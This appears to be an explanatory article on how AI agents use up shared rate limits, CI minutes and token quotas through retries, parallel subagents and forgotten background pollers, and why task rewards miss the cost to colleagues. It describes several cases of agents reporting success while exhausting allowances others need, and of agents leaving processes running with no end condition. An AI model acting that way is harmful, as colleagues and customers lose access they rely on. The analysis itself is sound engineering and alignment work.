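# Exhaustion of shared quotas and rate limits by AI agents

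## What is a shared quota, and who loses when it runs out?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as web services, command shells and browsers. Many of those tools have usage quotas that the agent shares with other people, and an agent that uses them heavily can leave nothing for the others, even if it completes its own task well.

A small team might keep its private code on GitHub, the code-hosting service, under the free plan for organisations. The plan includes 2,000 minutes a month of machine time for automatic builds and tests, known as continuous integration (CI). One evening a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test suite. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until morning, when every test passes and it reports success. A colleague then adds a small fix, but the job that should deploy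 it never starts because the month's minutes have been used up. If the account has no valid payment method, GitHub blocks further use and restores the allowance only when the next billing cycle begins.

The case is invented, but its scale is realistic. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that 168 CI runs in a project built with agents took 11,721.8 job-minutes in one night. That is nearly six times the free monthly allowance and nearly four times the 3,000 minutes in GitHub's paid Team plan. The total was so high because jobs ran at the same time, with each run splitting its browser tests into eight parallel parts. The 49 failed runs alone took 3,411 minutes, which GitHub charges for at the same rate as successful runs. Meiklejohn lost money rather than access, since the night used only about 90% of the project's $200 CI quota. Roughly twenty more runs at the same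 cost would have used up the rest.

### Rate limits, quotas and concurrency caps

A rate limit caps requests, tokens or jobs within a short period, after which capacity returns. A quota is a fixed allowance for a longer period, such as the monthly CI minutes above. A concurrency cap limits how many jobs run at once, and a slot opens whenever a job ends. Providers use these terms loosely (AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses "throttling quotas" for limits that recover in seconds), so how long capacity takes to return matters more than the label. Any of these limits is shared when several people, services or agents draw on it. An agent can also start subagents to do parts of its task in parallel, and their calls often count against the same limit as its own.

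GitHub's concurrency caps limit how many jobs an account can run at once. On standard machines, the cap is 20 jobs on the Free plan, 40 on Pro, 60 on Team and 500 on Enterprise. Team and Enterprise customers can also run up to 1,000 jobs on larger rented machines, including at most 100 on graphics processors. The cap for macOS jobs is much lower, at 50 on Enterprise and 5 on every other plan. All the repositories in an account have shared one cap since GitHub (2019) changed the rule. A single workflow run (one execution of a project's automation script) can generate up to 256 jobs, enough to fill a Team account's 60 slots and leave the other 196 waiting.

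The Python Packaging Authority, which maintains installation tools for the Python programming language, has had 20 GitHub Actions job slots to share among all its projects. In *Please be mindful of concurrency limits for GitHub Actions*, Ingram asked the maintainers to trim their automation because long or numerous jobs in one project slowed the queue for the rest. Ingram was writing about ordinary scripts, but agents add runs to the same kind of queue. According to *Jobs Queuing or Stuck in Not Running Preparing State*, from the competing service CircleCI, a waiting user sees a job marked "Not Running" once the organisation has 30 jobs in progress on the free plan or 80 on the Performance plan.

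### The token bucket

Many providers enforce rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. Its tokens are counters, unrelated to the tokens of text that language models read and write. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second until it is full. Each accepted request removes one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. Over any period of *t* seconds, the service therefore accepts at most *B* + *rt* requests, however many callers send them.

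AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* gives an example from Amazon ECS, a service that runs packaged applications. Requests to read the state of a group of machines draw on a bucket that holds 50 tokens and gains 20 per second. Each request uses one token, so a program can empty the bucket by making 50 requests in one second. If everyone then stops, the bucket is full again after 2.5 seconds. If the program instead keeps sending 20 requests a second, it uses each token as it arrives and the bucket stays empty.

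AWS keeps these buckets per account and per region, and requests from applications, command-line tools and the web console all draw on them. When a bucket is empty, AWS refuses the next request no matter who sends it, even a colleague who has sent only one request all day. Calls that change a running service, such as the one that rolls out a new version, share a bucket of 50 tokens that refills at 5 per second. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists a bucket of 1,000 tokens for launching virtual machines on its EC2 service, with a refill of 2 per second, so an empty bucket takes more than eight minutes to fill.

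A token bucket that refills slowly enough behaves like a quota. Let's Encrypt issues free certificates that many websites use for encrypted connections. Under its *Rate Limits*, one registered domain can receive 50 certificates in seven days, and the allowance refills by one every 202 minutes. An identical set of web addresses can receive only 5 in the same period, with one more allowed every 34 hours and no exceptions. Requests from any account count toward both limits. An agent that reinstalls a site five times while debugging can therefore leave a colleague unable to obtain the same certificate until the next day or later. The colleague can still get a certificate by adding another address to the set, if someone on the team knows this works and the domain hasn't reached its wider limit.

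### Scope decides who is affected

The scope of a limit is the unit it applies to, such as a user, key, project, installation or whole organisation. Providers often use the caller's credential, a key or token that identifies the caller, to determine whose limit a request counts against. Two agents that behave identically can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on the credentials their owners gave them.

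The two largest independent model developers set rate limits primarily by organisation. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists standard limits for the model Claude Fable 5.2 of 500,000 to 4,000,000 input tokens per minute, depending on the organisation's usage tier. Text that the model rereads from a cache does not count. An administrator can set a lower limit for a workspace, which is a subdivision of the organisation. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens per minute limits one workspace to 30,000, leaving at least 10,000 for the others. A workspace without its own limit can use the organisation's entire limit. Anthropic describes these figures as maximums and does not guarantee a minimum.

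OpenAI applies limits to each organisation and to each project inside it, and its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that these "are not individual user allowances". OpenAI models in some families also share a single limit, so an agent using one model can use up capacity that a colleague needs for another. People who think of each model as a separate service would find this hard to foresee.

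Google counts use of its Gemini API (the interface through which programs call its models) per project. A project's limits cover every application and internet address that uses it, according to *Rate limits and quotas* from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. A test agent and a public product in the same project therefore compete for the same quota.

On Google Cloud's enterprise platform, all customers share a pool of capacity, and each organisation has a threshold of 500,000 to 10,000,000 tokens per minute for each of the larger Gemini models. Traffic above the threshold still goes through when the pool has room. When demand is high, Google rejects this excess traffic first, but it can also refuse requests from customers who are under their thresholds, so one company's heavy use may cause another company's requests to fail.

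Under GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, each user has 5,000 API requests an hour, shared among their personal tokens and any apps that act for them. Certain enterprise apps have a higher limit of 15,000. If such an app makes 10,000 requests on a user's behalf, the user's own tokens have none left, but the app can still make 5,000 more. The first person an agent locks out may therefore be the developer who launched it. An app that acts under its own installation has a separate allowance of at least 5,000 requests an hour. The credential that GitHub supplies to CI jobs has 1,000 an hour for each repository, or 15,000 under an enterprise account. GitHub charges CI minutes to the repository's owner, whoever triggered the run, and anyone with permission to change the code can trigger one.

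Extra API keys under one organisation usually add no capacity, because the provider counts the use of all the keys against one limit. In the OpenAI forum thread *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*, a developer with several apps learned that the apps would still share the organisation's limit. Separate keys help show which app used what, and OpenAI lets customers set a monthly spending limit on a key. Customers get more capacity from a separate unit at the level where the provider counts use, such as a second Google project or a GitHub app's own installation.

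### Why organisations pool, and what a refusal looks like

When GitHub (2026) introduced pooled credits for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, the company argued that pooling avoids "stranded capacity", where one person's allowance sits unused while another person has run out. But pooling also makes each person's access depend on how much their colleagues use. In *Managing AI credits*, GitHub's guidance for administrators, Chiu (2026) warns that a few heavy users can exhaust the pool before others benefit, and lists work with agents among the typical heavy uses.

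Under GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, each Copilot Business licence adds 1,900 credits a month to a shared pool, so ten licences provide 19,000. Unless an administrator has capped individual use, one person's agents can spend the whole pool. The organisation then either pays a cent for each further credit or lets GitHub block the users. Until the next billing cycle begins or an administrator raises the budget, blocked users keep simple code completion but lose the features that consume credits. In private repositories, Copilot's automatic code review also uses up the allowance of GitHub CI minutes. Anthropic instead gives each seat an allowance for its coding agent, Claude Code. That allowance is the default limit, and paid use beyond it is optional.

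The table compares four resources that agents commonly share with people.

| Resource | What the provider counts | Who shares it | When it returns | What a refused user experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API requests | Calls per second, minute or hour | At GitHub, all of one user's tokens and apps; at AWS, everyone on the account in that region | Within seconds at AWS; at the hourly reset at GitHub | An error instead of an answer, often a 429 response, the standard web reply for too many requests |
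| Model tokens | Text that the model reads and writes per minute | The organisation at Anthropic; the organisation and project at OpenAI; the project at Google | Continuously at Anthropic | An assistant or product built on the model stops responding |
| CI minutes and job slots | Machine time per month; jobs in progress at once | Everyone who runs jobs in the owner's private repositories; for slots, all repositories in the account | Minutes at the next billing cycle; a slot when a job ends | Without minutes, tests and deployments do not start; without a slot, they wait |
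| Compute allocations | Machines launched | Everyone who launches machines from the same cloud account | At AWS, two launches' worth per second | The machine for an experiment or service does not start |

### A larger bill, a refusal and an overload

Heavy use by an agent can lead to a larger bill, refusals of service to others under the same limit, or an overload of the service itself. These outcomes affect different people, though all three are often called "running out". Whoever pays for the agent gets the bill. The refusals affect colleagues, customers or other agents who share the limit. Getting too little of a shared resource because others take it is called starvation. An overload can affect every customer of the service, including those who have used little of their own allowance.

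Rate limits exist largely to prevent overload. OpenAI says that one organisation's excessive requests could slow the API for everyone else, and it returns different errors when a model has too much traffic and when a customer has exceeded a limit. GitHub adds secondary limits for the same purpose, including a cap of 100 simultaneous requests. When an agent exhausts such a limit, the service is protected and outsiders keep their access, but the agent's colleagues who share the limit have their requests refused.

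Billing settings can determine whether exhausting a quota leads to an unexpected bill or a loss of access. If the team in the opening example had set up a payment method without a budget that stops use, its deployment would have gone ahead and it would have received an invoice. A spending cap protects the payer from an unexpected bill, but everyone else in the organisation loses access when it is reached. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, for example, an organisation can spend $500 a month. The API then pauses for the whole organisation until the first day of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit sooner.

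The same burst of work can also cause both losses. Phoenix (2026), in *Agents Broke the Economics of Your CI*, describes a week in which agents increased the number of code changes sixfold. Phoenix received a $74 invoice from a hosting company for a project that normally cost about $5 a month, and CI jobs waited more than half an hour for resources. The invoice gave Phoenix a reason to investigate, but no invoice records the half-hour a colleague loses.

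An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever made the decision. If an agent's test runs use up a shared quota and a colleague's deployment is refused as a result, the failed deployment is an externality, because the agent and its owner chose how many runs to start.

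## How do retry loops and parallel subagents use up a shared limit?

Software that calls a service over a network usually repeats failed calls, and an agent can contain several pieces of software that each do this. Suppose other programs have just used up a developer's hourly GitHub requests when an agent checks whether a test run has finished. GitHub refuses the request with a 429 response. The agent's client library (a ready-made package for calling a service, often called an SDK) waits briefly and retries up to three times. If all four attempts fail, the library reports an error to the agent framework, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The framework also retries the step, and the library makes another four attempts each time. When the framework gives up, the model is told that the tool has failed and may call it again, which restarts the sequence.

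### How one call becomes 64 requests

If the library, the framework and the model each allow four attempts, one intended call can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, gives the same number for ordinary web software in which three layers each retry three times after the first attempt. In general, *k* layers with *m* attempts each can send *m*ᵏ requests. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a call that passes through five layers, each of which tries three times, so the load on the database at the bottom can rise 243-fold.

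These figures are maximums. An agent sends all 64 requests only if the first 63 fail, and if the rate limit recovers within seconds, a request will normally succeed long before that. But if the limit is an allowance that doesn't reset until the end of the hour or the month, the agent will send all 64 requests and every one will fail.

A timeout can set off the same sequence, even though the service may have done the work and only replied too late. If the request was to start a machine or a test run, a retry can start a second one, and both count against the shared quota. Some Amazon interfaces, including the one that launches virtual machines, therefore accept an identifier that marks a request as a repeat. A library can reuse the identifier when it retries, but a model that writes the command again may well generate a new one, and the service will then treat the retry as a new request.

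Real systems stack retries. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested what happens to conversations when one model provider fails and software moves them to another. Its program retried each failed request up to five times, and had to let connections stay open for 300 seconds because Anthropic's client library was also waiting and retrying underneath. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had language models negotiate with each other. Its program allowed up to 10 retries after a rate-limit error and asked the model again up to three times if an answer was malformed, so a single decision could take up to 11 × 4 = 44 requests. The average was far lower. Over 950 games, only 20 decisions failed after every retry, all of them from one model that ran into sustained rate limits.

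Unlike an automatic retry script, a model can choose to do something else when a request fails. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that telling an agent that a tool is failing, and letting it adapt, "works surprisingly well"; the company combines this with automatic retry logic. An agent that works on another part of its task until the limit resets puts less load on the service than a script that keeps retrying. But if the agent keeps trying, each attempt needs another model call. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) notes that coding agents resend their earlier context with each request. A retry against GitHub's limit therefore also uses some of the organisation's model token limit, which may affect colleagues who aren't using GitHub.

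### What retries take from other callers

A refused request removes no token from a simple token bucket, but retries reduce other callers' chances of getting the tokens added later. If a bucket gains *r* tokens per second and callers together send *n* requests per second in random order, with *n* larger than *r*, each request succeeds with a probability of about *r*/*n*. For example, the Amazon bucket for changes to running services refills at 5 tokens per second. If an agent's retries add up to 49 requests per second and a colleague sends one, the colleague's request has a chance of about 5 in 50. The agent gets most of the new tokens because it sends more requests. The Amazon article calls retries "selfish" because the caller uses more of the server's time to improve its own chances.

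Some services also penalise requests made after the limit is reached. GitHub warns in its documentation that it may ban an integration that keeps making them. A ban affects everyone who relies on that integration, and it doesn't end when the hourly limit resets.

Retries can also use up an organisation's own worker slots. Companies often run agents' steps on a shared workflow engine, a program with a fixed number of these slots. According to *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026), the usual retry rules treat a 429 response as a passing fault and put the worker to sleep until the next attempt. The worker keeps its slot while it sleeps. A customer or team with many refused calls can therefore fill the slots with sleeping workers and leave none for other teams' steps, presumably including steps that don't need the exhausted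 service. The number of slots a team holds depends on how long its retries last and has little to do with how much work the provider accepts from it.

Retries also accumulate. In Google's example, programs send 10,100 requests per second to a server that accepts 10,000, an excess of one per cent. A second later, the programs retry the 100 refused requests along with 10,100 new ones, so the server refuses 200, and then 300 the second after that. Engineers call it a retry storm when retries add load that causes more failures. If refusing a request takes the server almost no work, as with a plain rate limit, the backlog clears once new requests fall below the limit. But if each refusal takes significant work, Google warns that retries can keep the server overloaded even after new requests drop to 9,000 per second.

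### Backoff and jitter

The standard remedy is to wait longer after each failure, which engineers call exponential backoff, and to make part of the wait random, which they call jitter. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* gives the most widely used version, known as full jitter, as

wait = random(0, min(*cap*, *base* × 2^*a*))

where *a* counts the failed attempts, *base* is the starting interval and *cap* is the longest wait allowed. With a base of one second and a cap of 30, the upper end of the range grows from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and then stays at 30. The caller picks a random moment within that range. A variant called equal jitter keeps half of the interval fixed and randomises the other half, so that no caller returns almost at once.

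If the wait before a retry has no random part, callers that fail together retry together. Pandey and Singh saw this when they moved 100 simultaneous conversations to a free tier of Google's Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute. Google accepted a handful, and the rest all waited exactly two seconds, retried at the same moment and failed again. At that pace, 100 conversations send up to 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 for every one the provider will accept. The lockout lasted until the test program ran out of network connections and crashed. Such a lockout can end without a crash if the provider doesn't count refused requests toward the limit, because 15 conversations then get through each minute and all 100 clear in about seven minutes. If refused requests do count, the retries may keep the limit exhausted indefinitely.

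Pandey and Singh then added backoff with jitter and completed 750 switches between providers without a dropped connection. They conclude that this remedy is both necessary and sufficient, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. The successful runs used Anthropic as the second provider because the free Gemini tier proved incompatible with 100 simultaneous sessions. Jitter spreads requests out but doesn't raise the limit, which on that tier was 15 requests a minute. Each session gave up after five retries, which took about a minute at most, so only about 30 of the 100 sessions would have got an answer.

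Their formula also adds little randomness. It sets the wait at min(30, 2^*a* + *u*) seconds, where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. After waits of roughly 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, all 100 sessions would return within about four seconds of each other, whereas full jitter could spread them over thirty. Once the doubling passes 30 seconds, every wait is exactly 30 seconds, with no randomness. Libraries described as using "backoff with jitter" can therefore behave quite differently. tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026) reports that full jitter did best in Amazon's simulations on server load and completion time combined. The article also says that most official libraries from model providers use full jitter by default, but advises developers to check.

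### Why waiting separately does not coordinate a group

Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff helps with a short spike because it moves some of the work to a quieter moment. During a long overload there is no quieter moment, so backoff helps only if it reduces the total amount of work.

Whether backoff reduces total traffic depends on how the callers are organised. A program that waits for each call to finish before making the next sends fewer requests when it backs off, because its later work waits too. A program that starts a new parallel task for every piece of work keeps sending first attempts, however long the earlier tasks wait. In Brooker's simulations, backoff worked very well with a few callers that each sent their requests in sequence, but had almost no effect on total traffic when the number of callers was effectively unlimited. He adds that a single program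 counts as many callers if it starts calls without waiting for earlier ones.

Backoff will slow down a small, fixed group of agents, such as eight subagents that each wait for an answer before continuing. It is less effective if the lead agent reacts to slow progress by starting more subagents, or if each subagent makes several calls at once. New subagents begin at full speed because they have not yet been refused.

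Even in a small group, backoff doesn't divide capacity fairly. An agent that has reached a backoff cap of 30 seconds with full jitter retries about every 15 seconds on average. A colleague's script that retries every second makes fifteen attempts for each of the agent's and will take nearly all the capacity that becomes free. If the agent retries more often than the script, the agent takes most of it instead. People are usually at a disadvantage, since someone who gets an error on a web page may try only twice before giving up.

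None of the callers can see how many others are waiting. According to the Amazon article, distributed systems have almost no way to coordinate all clients so that they make the right number of retries. Subagents of the same lead agent should be easier to coordinate, but the framework has to support it. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent couldn't steer its subagents while it waited for each set to finish, so it couldn't tell them to slow down. The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other either. A separate program can coordinate agents instead, by pausing them when little capacity remains, as the scheduler *HiveMind* (2026) does, or by enforcing a budget that caps retries across the whole system.

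### How subagents multiply ordinary requests

Parallel subagents can exhaust a limit even when no request fails or is retried. For example, a lead agent might start eight subagents, each of which opens a code change on GitHub and then polls GitHub, checking every five seconds whether its tests have finished. One subagent makes 3,600 / 5 = 720 requests an hour, and eight make 5,760. If they all use the developer's own token, they share that developer's limit of 5,000 requests an hour, which runs out after about 52 minutes. For the remaining eight minutes, GitHub also refuses requests from the developer's command-line tools and any other app that uses the same personal limit.

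The following table applies the same calculation to other numbers of subagents.

| Subagents polling every 5 seconds | Requests per minute | Requests per hour | When 5,000 requests are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 720 | Not within the hour |
| 6 | 72 | 4,320 | Not within the hour |
| 7 | 84 | 5,040 | After 59.5 minutes |
| 8 | 96 | 5,760 | After 52 minutes |
| 20 | 240 | 14,400 | After 21 minutes |
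| 50 | 600 | 36,000 | After 8 minutes |

GitHub has a separate limit on short bursts, but it does not protect the shared limit here. It allows 900 points a minute for this type of interface, and most read-only requests count as one point. Even 50 subagents stay below it, and Anthropic reports that early versions of its research agent sometimes started that many for a simple query.

If the eight subagents polled every six seconds instead of five, they would make 4,800 requests an hour and stay within the limit, though the developer would have only 200 left. For *n* subagents and a limit of *L* requests an hour, the interval has to be at least 3,600*n*/*L* seconds. A subagent that knows neither *n* nor *L* can't work this out, and five seconds is a reasonable interval for an agent that works alone.

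The credential that GitHub supplies to CI jobs has a lower limit of 1,000 requests an hour on ordinary plans. Two subagents polling at the same pace use up that limit in 42 minutes. Every other automated job in the repository that relies on the same allowance then fails until the hour ends.

Subagents also tend to start at the same moment, which matters for limits that refill by the second. To speed up its research system, Anthropic had the lead agent start three to five subagents together and had each use three or more tools at once, so one user's question produces at least 9 to 15 simultaneous calls. According to a 2026 post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, when such calls share a small limit, the first few use it up, the rest fail and retry, and the agent's own calls compete with each other for the rest of the session. If eight subagents each make one call and all three layers of retries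 are used in full, they can send up to 8 × 64 = 512 requests.

### How much more do multi-agent systems use?

The examples above assume that dividing a task among subagents increases the total number of requests. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show a clear increase, though its size varies widely. An increase isn't inevitable, since eight subagents could each do an eighth of the work.

Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, published in January 2026, reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as chat conversations and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, a ratio of nearly four between the two, though people presumably gave them different tasks. Multi-agent systems use more tokens because every subagent needs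 its own copy of the background information, the agents exchange messages, and results have to be summarised whenever one agent hands work to another. At a limit of 500,000 input tokens per minute, five subagents with 100,000 tokens of background each can make only one call apiece per minute, unless the background comes from a cache that doesn't count towards the limit.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. A single agent needed 7.2 turns per task on average. Agents that debated as equals needed 26.1, a lead agent with subagents needed 27.7, and a mixture of the two structures needed 44.3. Agents that worked separately without exchanging messages needed only 58% more turns than a single agent, so most of the increase in the other teams came from coordination. The extra turns often didn't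 improve results. A lead agent with subagents did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, and the average change across all six sets of tasks was close to zero. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may need fewer turns to coordinate.

Smaller studies report both higher and lower figures. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested predictions from clinical notes and found that a single agent used about 1,900 tokens per note, while structured groups of agents used 17,000 to 20,000. But asking a single agent the same question many times and combining the answers also took about 19,000, which suggests that the number of calls drives consumption, whether one agent makes them or several.

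*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) found a smaller increase. The multi-agent version made 5.08 model calls per question instead of 2.98, or 1.7 times as many, but took only 1.31 times as long because some agents ran at the same time. It therefore made about 30% more calls per second as well as more calls in total, which makes it harder to stay within a rate limit.

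An administrator can't predict consumption from the number of agents alone. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used about 121,000 tokens on average, nearly twice as many as multi-agent runs. The two groups answered different kinds of questions, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of how splitting a given task among agents would change its token use.

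### CI minutes and the cost of a push

With CI, a single action by an agent can use an hour of a shared allowance. Suppose a team on GitHub's Team plan, which includes 3,000 minutes a month, runs a 12-minute test suite on five configurations, such as different operating systems or programming language versions. Each push (an upload of changed code) then uses 5 × 12 = 60 minutes, even if the five jobs run in parallel and finish in 12 minutes, so 50 pushes exhaust the month's allowance.

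A person who pushes twice a day reaches 50 pushes after five working weeks. An agent that pushes a fix, waits 12 minutes for the tests and spends 3 minutes on the next fix reaches 50 in twelve and a half hours. Eight subagents doing this in parallel need about an hour and a half. They run at most 40 jobs at once, so the Team plan's cap of 60 simultaneous jobs doesn't slow them.

GitHub allows 50 re-runs of each workflow run, which is too many to protect the monthly allowance in this example. The original run and 49 re-runs use 50 × 60 = 3,000 minutes, so an agent that keeps repeating one failed run can use up the whole month's allowance before it reaches GitHub's limit.

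Under billing rules that took effect on 1 June 2026, Copilot code reviews use these minutes as well as the Copilot allowance. Previously, they counted only against the Copilot allowance. GitHub (2026) announced the change on 27 April, explaining that the reviewer had become an agent that calls tools and reads the wider repository, and that it runs on the same rented machines as tests. The change covers the Copilot Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise plans, and includes reviews requested by people without a licence if the organisation pays for them. Reviews in public repositories still use none of these minutes.

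After the change, two agents that may have no other connection can use up the same allowance. A coding agent from one company pushes a change, Copilot reviews it, the coding agent pushes again in response to the comments, and the tests and the review run again. If a review takes five minutes (an assumed figure) and the team has Copilot review every push, each push in the example uses 65 minutes instead of 60, and the allowance lasts for 46 pushes instead of 50. For a small project whose tests take two minutes, the reviews would use more of the allowance than the tests. GitHub advised customers to check their budgets beforehand and said they could run reviews on their own machines.

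### Slow exhaustion

An agent can also use up a quota too slowly to trigger any short-term limit. Suppose a developer asks an agent to monitor a website, and the agent creates a scheduled CI job that runs for one minute every 15 minutes. The job never occupies more than one slot, but it runs 96 times a day and uses 2,880 minutes in a 30-day month. On a plan with 3,000 minutes a month, that leaves 120 for everyone else, enough for two pushes in the example above.

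Jobs that hang have a similar effect. GitHub lets a job on its machines run for up to six hours unless the team sets a shorter limit. Nine jobs that run that long use more than a month's allowance on the Team plan. The maximum is five days on machines that customers supply themselves.

Such processes persist because nobody has specified when they should end. A person checking a test run stops when the result arrives or when it's time to go home, but a script that an agent starts in the background runs until something stops it, even if the agent has already reported its task as complete. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents under attack and in everyday use, recorded agents that started background processes with no end condition. Anthropic saw a related fault in its early research agents, some of which searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist or kept searching when they already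 had enough results.

Forgotten processes also add up. If an agent leaves one five-second poller running on GitHub after each task, the first six pollers stay within the developer's hourly limit. With seven, the limit runs out half a minute before the end of every hour. With eight, it runs out eight minutes early, and with ten, 18 minutes early. The developer would first notice an occasional error that goes away by itself, and the task that pushed usage over the limit may be no more at fault than the others.

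## Why does the agent's task reward not register the loss to others?

A task reward is the score developers use to train or judge an agent on its assigned task. For a coding agent, the score usually depends on whether the tests pass. If the agent uses up the month's CI minutes and a colleague's deployment never starts as a result, the score stays the same as long as the tests pass.

### The missing term

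Let *R* stand for the task reward and *C* for the agent's own cost in tokens, fees and time. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that maximises, at most,

*J* = *R* − *C*

and many rewards leave out *C* as well. The value to everyone who shares the limit is

*W* = *R* − *C* + *V*(*L* − *a*)

where *L* is the limit, *a* is the amount the agent uses, and *V* is the value that other people get from the remaining capacity. One more request raises *J* if it adds more to *R* than to *C*. It raises *W* only if that gain also exceeds what the others lose. The externality is the fall in *V*, which *J* leaves out.

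The formula simplifies by putting *R* and *V* in the same unit. A real reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, with no way to convert a colleague's lost afternoon into that unit. But the argument depends only on *V* being missing from *J*, whatever the unit.

### The same 900 requests at different speeds

Suppose an agent and ten colleagues share a limit of 100 requests a minute. The colleagues need 30 requests a minute between them, and the agent needs 900 requests to finish its task. If the agent makes 90 a minute, it finishes in 10 minutes but leaves only 10 a minute for its colleagues, so the service refuses 20 of their requests every minute, or 200 in all. If the agent makes 70 a minute, it takes about 12.9 minutes and the service refuses no requests.

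The table adds a pace in between and shows how three simple rewards would score each run.

| Agent's requests per minute | Minutes to finish | Colleagues' requests refused | Reward for success only | Success minus 0.01 per minute | Reward per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 200 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| 75 | 12 | 60 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.083 |
| 70 | 12.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.078 |

Both rewards that count time give the highest score to the run that does the most harm. The reward for success alone scores all three runs the same, so it doesn't push the agent towards any of them.

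Each extra minute the agent takes, up to 12.9, prevents 70 of its colleagues' requests from being refused. The slowest run is therefore best for the group unless a minute of the agent's time is worth more than 70 of those requests.

These figures assume that the service accepts all of the agent's requests, perhaps because the agent sends them at the start of each minute, and that nobody retries. If the service chose among the 120 requests at random, the colleagues would lose only 5 requests a minute and the agent would lose 15. If the agent then retried its refused requests, the colleagues would lose more.

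Penalising the agent for its own resource use doesn't solve the problem. Each of the three runs makes 900 requests, so a penalty per request is the same for all of them, and a penalty for time favours the fastest. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called CoRL that cuts the reward to zero if the agents exceed their budget. None of the three runs would exceed a budget of 1,000 requests.

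Liu and Li consider a run misaligned if another feasible run would achieve as much at lower cost. By that test, the run at 70 requests a minute is the wasteful one, unless someone counts the refusals as a cost. Their framework has a risk category that includes harm to the outside world, such as incorrect writes and deleted data. A refused request is harder to include because the error appears in the colleague's log, not the agent's.

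### Do developers reward speed?

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train agents to maximise reward per unit of time by penalising each action for the time it takes. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, a small model trained this way earned 19.2% more reward than a conventionally trained one within the same time budget. This goal is sensible for an agent that waits for its own programs to run, but under a shared limit it gives the scores in the table's last column.

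Other developers reward parallel work for part of the training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reward for the lead agent in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This reward combines the task result with a bonus for a real speedup over working in sequence and another for subagents that finish their work. The developers reduce both bonuses to zero during training, which removes the incentive to start unnecessary subagents to earn them. But the final reward doesn't penalize parallel work, so it doesn't discourage the agent from working in parallel where that helps the task.

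*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a lead agent that starts parallel subagents for research, and measures speedup but does not reward it. Training therefore does not always reward speed, and an agent can learn to work in parallel simply because doing so improves its answers.

A model that uses fewer tokens per task can still use more per minute. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, reports that its M2.5 model used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on a software-repair benchmark, down from 3.72 million for M2.1. Average running time fell from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes, partly because of better parallel tool calling. These averages imply that token use rose 30%, from about 119,000 to 154,000 a minute. The newer model uses less of a monthly token allowance for each task but can use up a per-minute limit faster.

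### The shadow price of capacity

The shadow price of a limit is the value of one more unit of capacity to the people who share it, which is also what they lose when the agent takes a unit they needed. In the example, the shadow price is zero while the agent makes fewer than 70 requests a minute, because its colleagues have no use for the spare capacity. Above 70, each extra request displaces one of theirs, and the shadow price is the value of the displaced request. The group benefits from another request by the agent only if that request is worth more than its own cost plus the shadow price.

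Economists and engineers calculate such prices for the companies that run AI models. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) derives the marginal cost of a query for each class of customer at each hour, given a fixed number of machines. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) calculates the shadow price of the chips in a simulated data centre over one Monday. The price is zero except during the four evening hours when demand reaches capacity, and it peaks at $1.51 per chip-hour.

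A flat penalty per request can't match harm that varies like this. Suppose each of the colleagues' requests is worth 1 unit. The fast run does 200 units of harm with 900 requests, so a designer might deduct the average, about 0.22 per request, from the agent's reward. This gives the right total for the fast run, but it also deducts 200 units from the run at 70 requests a minute, which harms nobody. The deduction would be the same at night, when the colleagues are asleep and the agent could use the whole limit and finish in nine minutes without harming anyone. The penalty therefore discourages harmless work. It is also too low to prevent harmful work, because during the day the 71st request in a minute loses the agent only 0.22 units while a colleague loses 1.

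Zhu finds the same pattern in a provider's profits. When the data centre has spare capacity, selling it at a fixed half-price discount earns almost as much as selling it at the best possible price. Over the whole day, the fixed price loses 1.8% of the profit from these sales, all of it in the four busy hours. This is the provider's loss, not the customers', but in both cases the fixed price works badly when capacity is scarce.

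He et al. argue that two requests with the same number of tokens can delay other customers by different amounts, depending on when they arrive and whether they come in a burst, so a flat price per token can't reflect the harm. Providers partly correct for this with discounts for work that can wait and higher prices for guaranteed capacity.

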